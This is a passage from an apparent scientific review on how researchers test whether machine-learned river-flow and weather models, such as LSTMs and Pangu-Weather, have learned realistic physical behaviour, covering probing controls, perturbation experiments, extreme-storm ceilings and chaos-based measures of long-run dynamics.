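De la Fuente and colleagues trained the Colorado model 20 times from different random starting weights, and the single cell state showed no consistent pattern across the runs. Some of this may be harmless, since different runs could have stored the same quantity with its sign reversed. But the redesign may also have made it unnecessary for the cell to store information about snow. If the gates can use the past 256 days of weather, much of the catchment's history no longer has to pass through the cell.

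De la Fuente, Bennett and colleagues (2025) studied 569 catchments in a follow-up, *A HydroLSTM-Based Machine-Learning Approach to Discovering Regionalized Representations of Catchment Dynamics*. They used a random forest, a large set of decision trees, to predict each catchment's gate weights from 17 attributes such as elevation and soil type. This made the weights more alike for similar catchments. They interpret the single cell as "potential streamflow", which the output gate then adjusts to current conditions. This interpretation helps describe what the network computes, but no instrument measures potential streamflow, so it is weaker evidence about the catchment than a match with measured snow would be.

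### Could the inputs alone explain the match?

Soil moisture is to a large extent a fading memory of rain, and so are many other things one could compute from a rainfall record. Suppose a real store loses 5% of its water each day, and a network keeps a running total of rain that loses 10% a day. If rainfall varies independently from day to day, the correlation between them is

√((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) / (1 − ab)

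where a and b are the fractions kept each day. With a = 0.95 and b = 0.9 this comes to 0.94, higher than any of the British soil scores, even though the network's total drains twice as fast as the real store.

The control is an input-only baseline, which predicts the same quantity from the inputs without using the network. Li, Qi and colleagues fitted a regression on past rain and potential evaporation at each of their 28 stations. It reached a correlation of 0.79, against 0.82 for LandWM. The regression had the advantage of learning from the stations' own soil data, so the gap slightly understates what the network adds. Still, reporting only the 0.82 would give a very misleading impression of how much the network had learned.

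To separate the two, they looked at 36 occasions when the satellite rainfall estimate missed a storm of at least 10 mm that a station's gauge had recorded. The regression could not respond to rain missing from its input, but LandWM also received satellite signals that depend on how wet the soil is. LandWM's change in soil moisture was closer to the sensor's than the regression's was for 26 to 28 of the storms, depending on the training run. The improvement was small in absolute terms. The sensor readings rose by a median of 0.052 (as a fraction of soil volume), and LandWM's soil moisture rose by 0.009.

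Language researchers use the same kind of baseline. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares probes on a language model's hidden states with a classifier that uses only surface features of the text. If certain words are enough to predict the answer, both the probes and the classifier will do well.

### Is the probe doing the work?

A flexible enough probe can compute the answer itself. *Excess Separability* (2026) explains that such a probe can recover any property computable from the input, so its accuracy means little without a baseline. The standard control, which the paper credits to Hewitt and Liang, is to fit the same probe to random labels. The gap between the real and random scores is the probe's selectivity. If a probe scores 95% on real labels and 90% on random ones, most of its success is probably memorisation. Pairing soil moisture with the wrong catchment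 is a similar but harsher test, because another catchment's soil moisture is far from random.

To test whether training put the information in the hidden states, researchers probe a network with the same design but random, untrained weights. Random labels can't test this. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) uses both controls on language models because they address different explanations for a probe's success.

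An untrained network can score almost as well on probes as a trained one. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) probed a network that builds molecules, and the untrained version scored within 0.036 of the trained one on every chemical property. For drug-likeness, the scores were 0.581 untrained and 0.586 trained. Training had clearly worked, since only the trained network could produce high-scoring molecules, but it barely changed the probe scores. An untrained LSTM also carries forward a mixture of past weather, which fades at a rate that depends on the gates' initial settings. It might well score highly on soil moisture, and neither of the controls by Lees and colleagues tests for this.

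### Does the network use it?

A probe can also succeed on information that has no effect on the output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* makes this point about probes in general, and neither a baseline nor an untrained network can resolve it. The control is an intervention on the hidden state. To raise a linear probe's estimate by an amount δ, an experimenter can replace the state h with

h + δ w / (w · w)

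and let the network continue from there. If δ stands for 20 mm of extra soil water, the predicted flow should rise over the following days much as it would in a wetter catchment. If nothing happens, the network was probably not using that direction in its hidden state. Experiments of this kind are more common in language models and game-playing networks than in hydrology.

A water store can match the measurements and still respond wrongly to added rain. Li, Qi and colleagues replaced LandWM's water balance with a generic recurrent network and kept the physical formulas for the satellite signals. The surface store still correlated with the ground sensors at 0.81. But when they added a storm of 20–50 mm over a single station's grid cell, the soil moisture there rose by only 0.002, compared with 0.108 at the sensors after natural storms of that size. When they added the same storm across the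 whole region, it rose by 0.112, close to the observed rise. The original LandWM's response was about right for the single cell (0.128) but far too small for the region (0.035). Real storms rarely wet one 9 km square and leave its neighbours dry, so the training data contained little information for separating the effects of local and regional rain in either version.

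## Controlled changes to the inputs

Li, Qi and colleagues found LandWM's faulty response to local rain by adding a storm to the inputs and changing nothing else. The same experiment works on any trained model, even a rainfall–runoff LSTM that outputs only river flow and has no labelled store to check. It shows how the model uses each input, which a score on the historical record can't show when several inputs rise and fall together.

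### Two runs that differ in one input

The experimenter runs the trained model on a weather record and saves the predicted flow. They copy the record, change one input (say, by adding 50 mm of rain on 10 May) and run the model again. Everything else is the same, so any difference between the two predictions is the model's response to the extra rain. The experimenter then compares that response with what the reference mechanism requires. Extra rain on 10 May can't change the flow on 9 May, it shouldn't lower the flow later, and it can't add more than 50 mm of water to the river.

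Hydrologists have used variants of this method for some years. *Capabilities of Deep Learning Models on Learning Physical Relationships* (2021) gave a trained LSTM invented temperature series, including a smooth yearly wave, and set rainfall to zero to isolate the model's response to temperature.

Li and colleagues point out that a model that ignores an input can pass every test that examines a single run, so 18 of the 37 tests in their benchmark compare two or more runs. They applied the benchmark to a publicly released flood-forecasting LSTM. The model outputs only flow, so just 11 of the tests were suitable, and it failed six. Adding a storm correctly left the predicted flow before the storm unchanged, and 60 mm of rain correctly produced more runoff on a wet catchment than on a dry one, by 16.4 mm. But after an added storm of 120 mm, the predicted flow later fell to 0.18 mm/day below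 its level in the run without the storm. Eight of the 28 models that could be given this test failed it, so the fault isn't limited to LSTMs.

### Responses that vary with size and timing

The simplest change is a brief pulse in one input, which reveals the model's impulse response. If every millimetre of rain had the same effect whenever it fell, one curve would describe a catchment completely:

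Q(j) = Σ R(k) P(j−k)

Here Q(j) is the flow on day j, P(j−k) is the rain k days earlier, and R(k) is the flow that one unit of rain adds k days later. In the example with two rain gauges, the true rule has R = 0.2, 0.16, 0.128 and so on.

Real catchments are less orderly. Suppose a catchment holding S mm of water releases S²/100 mm in a day. If it holds 20 mm, it releases 4 mm. Adding 10 mm of rain raises the release to 9 mm, an increase of 5 mm. Adding 20 mm of rain instead raises it by 12 mm, more than twice as much, so the response is nonlinear, meaning that it isn't proportional to the size of the pulse. If the catchment already holds 40 mm, 10 mm of rain raises the release by 9 mm, so the response also varies with time as the catchment gets wetter and drier.

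A storm's effect on streamflow also depends on the weather that follows it. Kirchner (2024), in *Characterizing nonlinear, nonstationary, and heterogeneous hydrologic behavior using ensemble rainfall–runoff analysis (ERRA)*, simulated a catchment receiving ten identical storms and measured each storm's effect by running the model with and without it. The effect of the eighth storm peaked during the ninth, because the new rain pushed out more of the water that the eighth had left behind. A useful impulse response therefore has to depend on the delay, the size of the pulse and the conditions at the time.

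### Warm spells that raise the river

Bayati, Ameli and Razavi (2026), in *Interrogating the Functional Realism of Deep Learning Rainfall–Runoff Models*, extracted responses of this kind from an LSTM for 672 North American catchments where it predicted flow well. They traced the effect of isolated pulses in precipitation, temperature and potential evaporation (the evaporation that would occur if water were unlimited) on the simulated flow. The responses could vary with the size of the pulse, the delay and the date.

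In over 70% of the catchments dominated by rain, a short rise in temperature increased the simulated flow even when no rain fell. It also made the simulated catchment respond faster. Where there is little snow to melt, warmth should mainly increase evaporation, so the flow should fall slightly or hardly change. In snowy catchments, the LSTM often used potential evaporation as if it caused snowmelt. Potential evaporation doesn't melt snow, but sunshine and warmth drive both, so it predicts melt as long as the usual relationship holds. The HydroLSTM of De la Fuente and colleagues also put large weights on potential evaporation in a snowy Colorado catchment, which looked like sensible hydrology when they examined the weights.

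Bayati and colleagues suggest several origins for the errors:

- The season affects both temperature and flow, so a network can confuse the effect of one with the effect of the other.
- One network learns from snowy and rainy catchments together, and in the snowy ones warmth really does raise the flow.
- Networks tend to settle on the simplest pattern that predicts well, even if it is a shortcut.
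- The inputs may leave out something that matters, and temperature may take its place.

Mixed training has the best support from other work, because Reichert and colleagues found that an LSTM trained only on the lowest-lying US catchments mostly responded to warming as experts expected. To address the causes, Bayati and colleagues propose handling the inputs differently, accounting for catchment type during training, and adjusting the model where a particular fault appears.

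The 70% figure is a share of catchments and doesn't measure how large the false rise is. The LSTM does well in these catchments, so on the historical record the false rise is presumably small, or other errors cancel it. Some rain-dominated catchments also get a little snow, so part of the rise could be real melt. Repeating the count using only pulses in months without snow would settle that.

### The same measurement on model and river

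Nobody can rerun a real river without last Tuesday's storm. Kirchner's Ensemble Rainfall–Runoff Analysis (ERRA) instead estimates the average response from the record, by fitting

Q(j) = Σ R(k) P(j−k) + α + e(j)

where α absorbs any constant bias and e(j) is the error on day j. The fit uses every time step, including dry ones. It corrects for errors that persist from one step to the next, which would otherwise look like part of the catchment's response. The older unit hydrograph method forces R to add up to 1, so that all the "effective" rain reaches the river. ERRA leaves the total free, since some rain evaporates or sinks into deep groundwater. It can also estimate separate responses for light and heavy rain, or for wet and dry ground.

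ERRA needs only a rain series and a flow series, so it works equally well on observed flow and on an LSTM's simulated flow. Kirchner (2026) uses it to compare the two. Applying the same procedure to both is an advantage because any bias in the method affects the two responses in much the same way. The test also uses real weather as input, so nobody can object that it is unnatural.

ERRA can't detect a fault that doesn't affect the simulated flow. If an LSTM reproduced the observed flow exactly, its estimated responses would match the river's exactly, whatever its mechanism, so even the model that used the wrong rain gauge would pass. ERRA is therefore best at explaining where a model's errors come from, for example if it responds too weakly to heavy rain on wet ground. Bayati and colleagues can detect reliance on the wrong input, but they have to judge the model's response by an argument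 about what effect a warm day should have, because they have no observed response to compare it with.

### Required relations between two predictions

Reichert and colleagues borrowed a method from software testing called metamorphic testing. A programmer may not know the correct output for one input but may know how the outputs for two related inputs must compare, and can test that relation instead. For example, a programmer can check that sin(x) equals sin(π − x) without knowing the correct value of either. For a river model, a relation might be that 10% more precipitation must never reduce the average flow.

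Passing such a test proves little, since a model that always predicts river flow as half the rainfall would pass this one. Failures are more useful. For example, the LSTM trained on all 671 catchments often predicted higher flow under warming. *Hybrid models generalize better to warmer climate conditions* (Bohl, Wood and colleagues, 2026) reports that Reichert and colleagues also found that the sign of an LSTM's response to a changed climate can depend on its training set and on settings such as its size. Two networks with similar scores could therefore predict opposite effects of warming on a river's flow.

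It is less clear whether more training data helps. Reichert and colleagues saw no improvement in realism from adding catchments. But Wi and Steinschneider (2022) found that an LSTM trained on 15 Californian catchments often wrongly predicted more annual runoff under warming, and that one trained on 531 catchments across the United States did so less often. Fifteen is very few, so the gain may come mostly from having a reasonable number of catchments. Extra catchments can also introduce the mixture of rain and snow that Bayati and colleagues blame.

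### Four degrees of warming

A response with the right sign can still be much too large. Wi and Steinschneider (2024), in *On the need for physical constraints in deep learning rainfall–runoff projections*, tested the size of the response by using a known flaw in some estimates of potential evaporation. The Hamon method uses only temperature and day length, while the Priestley–Taylor method also uses net radiation, which supplies the energy for evaporation. The two agree closely in today's climate because warm days are usually sunny, but they diverge if temperature rises and sunshine doesn't. At 10 °C, four degrees of warming raises Hamon's estimate by about 28% and Priestley–Taylor's by only about 10%. Earlier research had found the energy-based estimates more realistic.

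Wi and Steinschneider trained three conventional models and three neural networks on 141 catchments around the Great Lakes, once with Hamon's estimate of potential evaporation and once with Priestley–Taylor's. They then added 4 °C to every day's temperature, recalculated potential evaporation and left precipitation and sunshine unchanged. With Hamon's estimate, the median fall in average flow was between 17% and 25% for every model. With Priestley–Taylor's, the conventional models predicted a fall of only 6% to 9%, but the standard LSTM still predicted 20%.

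The LSTM barely used the potential evaporation it received. This alone is not a fault, because it also received temperature and sunshine and could have calculated evaporation from those. A network that did this correctly would give the same answer with either estimate of potential evaporation. The fault is in the size of the fall. This judgement relies partly on the conventional models, which can disagree badly with each other, though the three were close here.

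A second LSTM, trained on 531 catchments across the United States without potential evaporation as an input, predicted an even larger fall in flow of about 25% in the Great Lakes region. To find out why the predicted fall was too large, Wi and Steinschneider compared pairs of US catchments with almost identical precipitation. When one catchment was 4 °C warmer, it had on average about 20% less flow, 9% more sunshine and 20% more potential evaporation. Warming a catchment without adding sunshine raises potential evaporation by only about 11.5%. The LSTM seems to have learned how flow differs between cooler and warmer places and applied that difference to a warmer future, including the effect of extra sunshine, which was not part of the experiment.

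A change to the network's design largely fixed the problem. Wi and Steinschneider started from a mass-conserving LSTM, which can send unlimited water to an outlet for losses, and returned any loss above potential evaporation to the river:

flow = Σ q(d) + max(0, q(loss) − PET)

where the sum covers all the other cells, q is the water each releases, and PET is potential evaporation. This version responded to the two estimates much as the conventional models did. That is not very surprising, since the new rule gives potential evaporation a direct role in the output. Better evidence comes from its losses, which it never trained on. They matched a satellite-based evaporation dataset about as well as the best conventional models did, while the ordinary mass-conserving network came last. Even this comparison is not fully independent, because the dataset also uses Priestley–Taylor estimates.

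Li and colleagues found the opposite error in the flood-forecasting LSTM. When they raised the input air temperature by 3 °C, predicted flow fell in every trial, but in three of the five it fell by less than the test required. In one, each extra millimetre of potential evaporation reduced flow by 0.088 mm, compared with 0.20 mm in a simple model that conserves water exactly. So different LSTMs predict higher flow in a warm spell, too large a drop in a warmer climate, or hardly any drop, and a result from one clearly can't be assumed to hold for LSTMs in general. These findings don't strictly conflict, though. In training data, a warm day may come with melting snow while a warm climate comes with strong sunshine, and a network that learned both associations would make both kinds of error.

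### Storms larger than the record

Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*, tested how LSTMs respond to extreme rain. They trained five LSTMs on 196 Swiss catchments. In the records of 25 catchments, they replaced 201 real episodes of heavy rain with storms expected once in 50, 100 or 300 years, using the statistical estimates that engineers rely on. For comparison, they ran a hybrid model in which an LSTM sets the parameters of a conventional river model.

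The LSTMs could not predict a flow above 73 mm a day under any circumstances. (Dividing flow by catchment area puts it in the same units as rain.) The largest flow in their own training data was 183 mm a day. The limit follows from the last two steps of the calculation. Each number in the hidden state is

h(i) = o(i) · tanh(c(i))

where the output gate o(i) lies between 0 and 1 and tanh squashes the cell state to between −1 and 1. The final layer computes

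flow = b + Σ w(i) h(i)

so the flow can never exceed b + Σ |w(i)|, whatever the weather. Nothing prevents training from choosing larger weights. But only 66 days in the training data had flows above 73 mm, about 0.01% of the total, and fitting those days better might have made ordinary days worse.

In practice, the LSTMs' predictions peaked even lower, at 60 mm a day after a one-day storm of 304 mm, and 1,000 mm of rain a day for several days didn't raise that maximum. For the three most responsive events, rainfall increased by 39% between the 50-year and the 300-year storm, while the LSTMs' peak flow rose by only 6% and the hybrid's by 51%. The share of rain that ran off shrank in the LSTMs, whereas hydrologists generally expect it to grow in larger storms, as more of the ground becomes saturated. *Quantifying nonlinearity and nonstationarity in catchment runoff response using Ensemble Rainfall-Runoff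 Analysis* (Kirchner, 2025) likewise describes real catchments as frequently responding more than proportionally to heavier rain.

The gates limited the model's response to heavier rain more than saturation of the cell states did. In most one-day storms, the input gate shut out the new rain or the forget gate discarded much of what the cell already held. Saturation can also limit the response, because once tanh(c) is close to 1, more water in the cell changes almost nothing. Baste and colleagues counted a cell as saturated when tanh(c) was above 0.9 or below −0.9. In one-day storms, between about 41% and 75% of the cells were saturated, and the number hardly changed as the storms grew.

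An LSTM's update rule helps explain why storm duration matters. Each day the LSTM adds the input gate times a candidate value to each cell. Neither can exceed 1, so a single day can add at most 1 to a cell, however hard it rains. A cell has to reach about 1.47 before tanh(c) passes 0.9, so an empty cell needs at least two days to saturate. Baste and colleagues did find many more saturated cells in three-day storms.

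They also tried to raise the ceiling:

| Model | Highest possible flow (mm/day) | Highest flow reached | Highest flow in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, 64 cells, Swiss data | 73 | 60 | 183 |
| LSTM, 256 cells, Swiss data | 120 | 75 | 183 |
| LSTM, 256 cells, Swiss and US data | 194 | 110 | 299 |
| Hybrid model, Swiss data | no limit | 144 | 183 |

Larger networks and more varied data clearly help, but none of the LSTMs predicted a flow close to the largest flood in its training data. Baste and colleagues also changed the training objective to penalise the worst error more heavily. This raised the network's ceiling to 101 mm, but its predicted flows didn't rise to match, and its median efficiency fell from 0.84 to 0.75. A newer kind of LSTM with exponential gates had a ceiling of only 66 mm. None of these changes fixed the flaw, though it may well be fixable, since an LSTM can have larger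 weights.

The hybrid is also an imperfect reference. Its flow rises roughly in proportion to the rain, but the theory predicts that it should rise more steeply. On the 201 real episodes that the artificial storms replaced, the LSTMs were more accurate than the hybrid, with a typical error of 1.08 mm a day against 1.22.

Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning rainfall–runoff predictions of extreme events*, give more reason not to dismiss LSTMs for flood prediction. They left the highest flows out of training, then compared the LSTM's predictions of those flows with real measurements. According to Baste and colleagues, the LSTM beat one of two conventional models on the most extreme events and was only slightly worse than the other. In later studies with similar tests, hybrid models did better, though only by a small margin in one of them. Li and colleagues cite the same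 2022 experiment as evidence that LSTMs lose more accuracy than well-calibrated conventional models beyond their training range. Both readings can be right, because a model that is more accurate within its training range can lose more accuracy beyond it and still perform about as well as the others.

These results are compatible with a ceiling on the flow a network can predict. Withheld floods can be larger than anything in training and still lie below that ceiling. An LSTM could then predict most of them well and fail only on the very largest, which matter most for designing a dam. A good average score on extreme floods would therefore be weak evidence that the model is fit for that purpose. The flood-forecasting LSTM tested by Li and colleagues had a similar problem. When they scaled up the largest storm by as much as ten times, adding 526 mm of rain, the model predicted that only 35 mm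 of it would run off, although the catchment's soil could hold no more than 320 mm.

### A weather model in an invented atmosphere

Learned models sometimes work on artificial inputs. Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, ran four classical experiments on Pangu-Weather, a global forecasting model that Huawei trained on ERA5. They started from a time-averaged atmosphere, which is much smoother than any real day's weather, and held it steady. They added one local disturbance and watched how its effects spread.

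| Disturbance | What theory predicts | What Pangu-Weather produced |
|---|---|---|
| Constant heating in the tropics | A known pattern of winds around the heating, with waves spreading towards the poles | Both |
| A local disturbance on the winter jet stream over the North Pacific | A growing storm with warm and cold fronts | Realistic storms and fronts, and later some small polar storms |
| A change in the height of a pressure surface, with no matching wind | Winds adjust until they balance the pressure | Balance after about six hours |
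| A weak low-pressure area in the subtropical Atlantic | A hurricane, if the low is strong enough and the air is moist | A hurricane if the low was deeper than about 5 hPa, and none without humidity |

The hurricane experiment is the most convincing. Without moisture, the model no longer produced a hurricane, as expected if it represents condensing water vapour as the storm's source of energy. A model that had only memorised what usually follows a low in that part of the Atlantic might have produced one in dry air too. The adjustment of the winds is also hard to explain by memorisation, since the real atmosphere almost never starts so far out of balance.

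Hakim and Masanam mainly judged whether the responses had realistic structure and timing, which is less strict than checking them against a numerical solution of the equations. The disturbances were also fairly large, and a model can pass these tests and still predict the growth of tiny disturbances badly. Even so, the experiments make it hard to argue that Pangu-Weather only matches patterns from its training data.

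### When the input is too artificial

Training a network on real weather doesn't ensure that it will behave well on weather that could never happen. Li and colleagues accept that their tests can't always distinguish a violation of physics from the effect of an input too far outside the training data. One of the flood-forecasting LSTM's six failures is uninformative because the network has no input for the length of a step. When the team supplied the same weather hourly instead of daily, the network treated each hour's rainfall rate as a whole day's rain, and its runoff changed by 73.8% of the rainfall. Details of the set-up can also affect the results, as when a reasonable choice for a single missing catchment attribute changed two verdicts for another model.

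How much a failure on changed inputs matters depends on the claim. If someone wants to use an LSTM to predict river flow in a climate 4 °C warmer, a failure on inputs warmed by 4 °C counts against that use, whatever caused it. But the same failure is weak evidence that the network uses the wrong process in today's climate, because it might work well there and fail only on unfamiliar combinations of inputs.

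Some changes to the inputs are much less unusual than others. In US catchments, daily temperature and sunshine have a median correlation of 0.85. If temperature has a standard deviation of 10 °C over the year, then among days with the same sunshine its standard deviation would still be about 10 × √(1 − 0.85²), or 5.3 °C. A single day that is 4 °C warmer than expected from its sunshine is therefore quite ordinary, but a whole year of such days would be unusual. On this reasoning, a wrong response to a brief, moderate warm spell, as Bayati and colleagues found, is better evidence about the process a network has learned than a wrong response to permanent warming.

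Experimenters can also make the altered inputs more realistic. Baste and colleagues replaced rain only on days that were already very wet, so that temperature and sunshine would be roughly right for a storm. They acknowledge that this doesn't fully preserve the relationships between inputs, but this limitation doesn't affect their main finding, the 73 mm ceiling. The ceiling comes from the network's weights and lies below floods in the training data, so it would be a fault even without the artificial storms.

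The best way to address concerns about unnatural inputs is to test models on a real change in conditions. Bohl and colleagues trained models on the years 1960–1990 and tested them on the warmer years 2000–2023, so every combination of inputs in the test had actually occurred. Observed average flow fell by 4.6% to 9.4% between the two periods, depending on the comparison, while the LSTM's predictions fell by 8.5% to 12.6%. A conventional model and a hybrid both came closer to the observed change. The LSTM exaggerated the decline, as Wi and Steinschneider found with artificial warming, so their result is harder to dismiss as a product of unnatural inputs.

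The LSTM was still the most accurate of the three models. Its median efficiency was 0.74 to 0.79, compared with 0.68 to 0.71 for the hybrid and 0.53 to 0.56 for the conventional model, and it fell by only 0.04 to 0.05 in the warmer period. Someone choosing a model by its error in those years would have picked the LSTM, even though it exaggerated the effect of the warming the most.

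## Long-run behaviour and the growth of small errors

In the river examples, small errors fade. Under the toy rule, where each day's flow is four fifths of the previous day's plus some rain, a mistake in today's flow shrinks by a fifth every day. In the atmosphere, small errors grow, and two almost identical states lead to completely different weather within a few weeks. Even a perfect model can't predict such a system far ahead, so large errors in a long forecast don't show that the model is wrong. Researchers can still check whether the model behaves like the real system over a long run, and whether small errors grow at the same rate in both.

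### Chaos, attractors and Lyapunov exponents

The best-known example is a simple model of convection that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1963. Three numbers describe its state, and they change according to

dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

These equations are deterministic. From almost any starting point, the state soon moves onto a thin, two-winged shape and stays there, looping around one wing and then the other in an order that never repeats. This shape is the system's attractor, the set of states on which it settles. The attractor of a pendulum with friction is a single point, because the pendulum always ends up hanging still. For a steady oscillation, the attractor is a closed loop.

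The Lyapunov exponent λ is the average exponential rate at which nearby trajectories separate. If two runs start a tiny distance δ(0) apart, the distance after time t is roughly

δ(t) = δ(0) · e^(λt)

A positive λ is the defining feature of chaos. A repeating cycle has λ = 0, and the toy river has λ = ln 0.8, or about −0.22 a day. A system has as many exponents as variables, and the largest one dominates the growth of errors. Lorenz's system (Lorenz 63) has exponents of about 0.91, 0 and −14.57. The strongly negative one means that states near the attractor fall onto it quickly.

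With an exponent of 0.9, an error of 0.001 reaches size 1 after ln(1000)/0.9, or about 7.7 time units. Measuring the starting state ten times more accurately delays this by only 2.6 units. Some time later the error is as large as the attractor itself, and even a forecast made with the true equations is no closer to reality than a state picked at random from the attractor.

Once small errors have grown until the predicted and true states are unrelated, average error ranks a wrong model above the true equations. The squared difference between two unrelated states averages twice the variance, so the true equations would have a Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency of −1. A model that always predicts the mean would score 0, even though it has no dynamics.

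Researchers can compute the exponent of a trained recurrent network from the network itself. Hess, Monfared and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Teacher Forcing for Learning Chaotic Dynamics*, give the formula

λ = lim (1/T) ln ‖J(T) · J(T−1) ⋯ J(2)‖

where T grows without limit and J(t) is a table of how much each number in the hidden state at step t changes if a number at step t−1 changes slightly. Multiplying the tables gives the effect of a small change at the start on the state at the end, and the double bars measure its size.

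The same product appears in the calculation used to adjust the weights during training. If a network has correctly become chaotic, the product grows exponentially with the length of the training sequence, and the adjustments become too large to be useful. LSTMs have this problem too. Developers therefore train on short stretches of data, or use teacher forcing, which repeatedly pulls the hidden state back towards values inferred from the data. In both cases, training hardly tests what the network does when it runs on its own for a long time.

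### Substitutes for pointwise error

One alternative is to compare where the two systems spend their time. The researcher divides the space of possible states into boxes, runs the true system and the model for a long time, and records the fraction of time that each spends in box k. Calling these fractions p(k) and q(k), the state-space divergence is

D_stsp = Σ p(k) ln( p(k) / q(k) )

D_stsp is zero if the model and the true system spend the same fraction of time in every box. Suppose Lorenz 63 spends half its time on each wing and a model spends 90% of its time on one. With one box per wing, D_stsp is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), or 0.51. Hess and colleagues divide each variable's range into 30, which gives 27,000 boxes for a system with three variables. Dozens of variables would need far too many boxes, so for those systems they place a narrow probability distribution around each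 visited state and compare these distributions instead.

D_stsp takes no account of order. Shuffling the true record would leave it at zero, even though the shuffled record jumps all over the attractor. A second measure therefore compares power spectra, which give the share of a variable's fluctuations at each frequency. If f(ω) and g(ω) are the two spectra, each scaled to add up to 1, the Hellinger distance between them is

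H = √( 1 − Σ √( f(ω) g(ω) ) )

and D_H is its average over all variables. It runs from 0 for identical spectra to 1 for spectra with no frequency in common.

Weak components barely affect D_H. If 1% of a variable's power lies in fast fluctuations and the model has none of them, H is only 0.07. That is lower than the excellent score of 0.09 that Hess and colleagues report for their own method on Lorenz 63. *Position* (2026) suggests comparing the logarithms of the spectra, so that weak fast fluctuations count as much as strong slow ones. This could matter a great deal in weather, because errors grow fastest in small, weak motions.

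*PhyxMamba* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses two further measures, the error in the largest Lyapunov exponent and the correlation dimension. The correlation dimension describes how fully the attractor fills the space around it. It is the slope of ln C(r) against ln r, where C(r) is the fraction of pairs of visited states that lie within a distance r of each other. Doubling r doubles the number of these pairs if the states lie along a curve, which gives a dimension of 1, and quadruples it if they lie on a flat surface, which gives 2. The Lorenz 63 attractor has a correlation dimension slightly above 2.

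A recording of the true system played backwards would get a perfect score on D_stsp, D_H and the correlation dimension, since it contains the same states and frequencies. Only the Lyapunov exponent would show the difference. Reversing Lorenz 63 flips the signs of all three exponents, so the largest becomes 14.57 instead of 0.91.

### When short-term error ranks models differently

Hess and colleagues tested several networks on 60 seconds of electrical activity from 64 electrodes on a person's scalp. They measured the squared error 20 steps (an eighth of a second) ahead, then let each network run freely to compute the long-run measures. Earlier work had estimated that small errors in this record double about every 41 steps. One small network appears twice, trained with two kinds of teacher forcing. The sparse kind resets the state completely at intervals, while the generalized kind moves it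 a fixed fraction of the way towards the data at every step.

| Network and training method | Error after 20 steps | D_stsp | D_H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, generalized forcing | 0.55 | 2.1 | 0.11 |
| Small network, sparse forcing | 0.25 | 14 | 0.50 |
| Larger network, a variant of sparse forcing | 0.34 | 3 | 0.13 |

Someone who looked only at the error would pick the second network, whose long-run behaviour is by far the worst. This isn't a fair comparison of the training methods, because Hess and colleagues didn't tune how often sparse forcing resets the state, and they noticed that other intervals could work better. They also had to take the long-run reference from the training data because the recording was so short. Even with these caveats, these two trained networks rank in opposite orders on error and long-run behaviour. The third network does fairly well on every measure,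 so accuracy over a few steps and realistic long-run behaviour don't inherently conflict.

Liu and colleagues found a similar reversal on Lorenz 63. A reservoir computer, a network whose internal connections stay at random values, had a short-term percentage error of 18, compared with 59 for a piecewise-linear recurrent network. But it did worse on two measures of long-run behaviour, with a D_stsp of 29.4 against 13.0 and an error in the correlation dimension of 0.58 against 0.27. The two networks' errors in the Lyapunov exponent were almost equal.

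Such reversals occur partly because the long-run shape of an attractor can depend on details of the learned rule. In *Optimal Recurrent Network Topologies for Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, Hemmer, Brenner and colleagues (2024) removed single weights from networks trained on Lorenz 63. Some removals wrecked the attractor and others hardly changed it, and the size of a weight did not predict the effect of removing it.

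The long-run measures can also mislead. Liu and colleagues included Parrot, a method from *Context parroting* (2025) that forecasts by copying from the data it has just received. Among five ready-made forecasters not trained on Lorenz 63, Parrot had the highest short-term error and the lowest D_stsp. Every state it copies lies on the true attractor, so copying scores well on D_stsp even though Parrot has no rule for how the system moves.

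The short test probably helped. Liu and colleagues ran each model for about 300 steps, or ten Lyapunov times (1/λ each). *True Zero-Shot Inference of Dynamical Systems Preserving Long-Term Statistics* (2025) uses 10,000 steps, on the grounds that D_stsp and D_H are meaningful only over long runs. A method that kept repeating a short passage would miss most of the attractor over that length.

### The butterfly effect

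In Lorenz 63, each tenfold improvement in the starting measurement adds 2.6 time units to the forecast, so the forecast can be extended indefinitely. Forecasts of the atmosphere are thought to have a limit, because it contains motions of many sizes and errors in the smaller ones grow faster. Suppose that errors take four days to spread from ordinary storms to the largest weather patterns, two days to reach ordinary storms from the next smaller size, one day from the size below that, and so on, halving each time. Confining the initial error to ever smaller motions then extends the forecast to 4 + 2 + 1 + 0.5 + … days, which never exceeds eight. These numbers are invented, but Lorenz made an argument of this kind in 1969.

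Many meteorologists reserve the name "butterfly effect" for this stronger claim, that there is a finite limit which no improvement in measurement can overcome. It has a recognisable signature: the smaller the initial error, the faster it multiplies. To look for it, researchers run a forecast many times from slightly different starting states and measure how far the winds spread apart. The usual measure is the difference kinetic energy,

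DKE = average over the globe of ½ [ Var(u) + Var(v) ]

where u is the eastward wind, v is the northward wind and Var is the variance across the runs. In physics-based models, DKE from the tiniest perturbations grows by orders of magnitude within a day or two. Under ordinary chaos, as in Lorenz 63, it grows at the same exponential rate whatever the size of the perturbation.

In 2023, Selz and Craig looked for rapid growth of small errors in Pangu-Weather, but found that small perturbations grew slowly, at a rate that didn't depend on their size. In a 2026 follow-up, they found the same in AI weather models of very different designs, including NeuralGCM, a hybrid that combines learned components with a conventional solver for large-scale flow. A few models appeared to show rapid growth, but much of it was rounding noise from graphics processors, which shrank or vanished when they ran the models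 on ordinary processors.

### Four probabilistic models

Those experiments added perturbations by hand. Newer models generate their own range of forecasts by drawing random numbers, and developers train them to produce a realistic spread. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) compares 50 forecasts from each of four such models with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. The four models are GenCast from Google DeepMind, FourCastNet 3 from Nvidia, AIFS-ENS from ECMWF, and the probabilistic version of NeuralGCM.

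In all four models, the peak of the spread moved to larger scales over five days, as it should. Chen and colleagues also conclude that the models reproduce the rapid early growth of small errors poorly, but the evidence comes almost entirely from NeuralGCM. At a scale of about 400 km, its spread began at less than a tenth of the physics-based ensemble's and then shrank when it should have grown rapidly. The other three began with about as much spread at that scale as the physics-based ensemble, whose spread was already at its maximum. Their spread had no room to grow, so the experiment can't show whether those three models would reproduce the rapid early growth.

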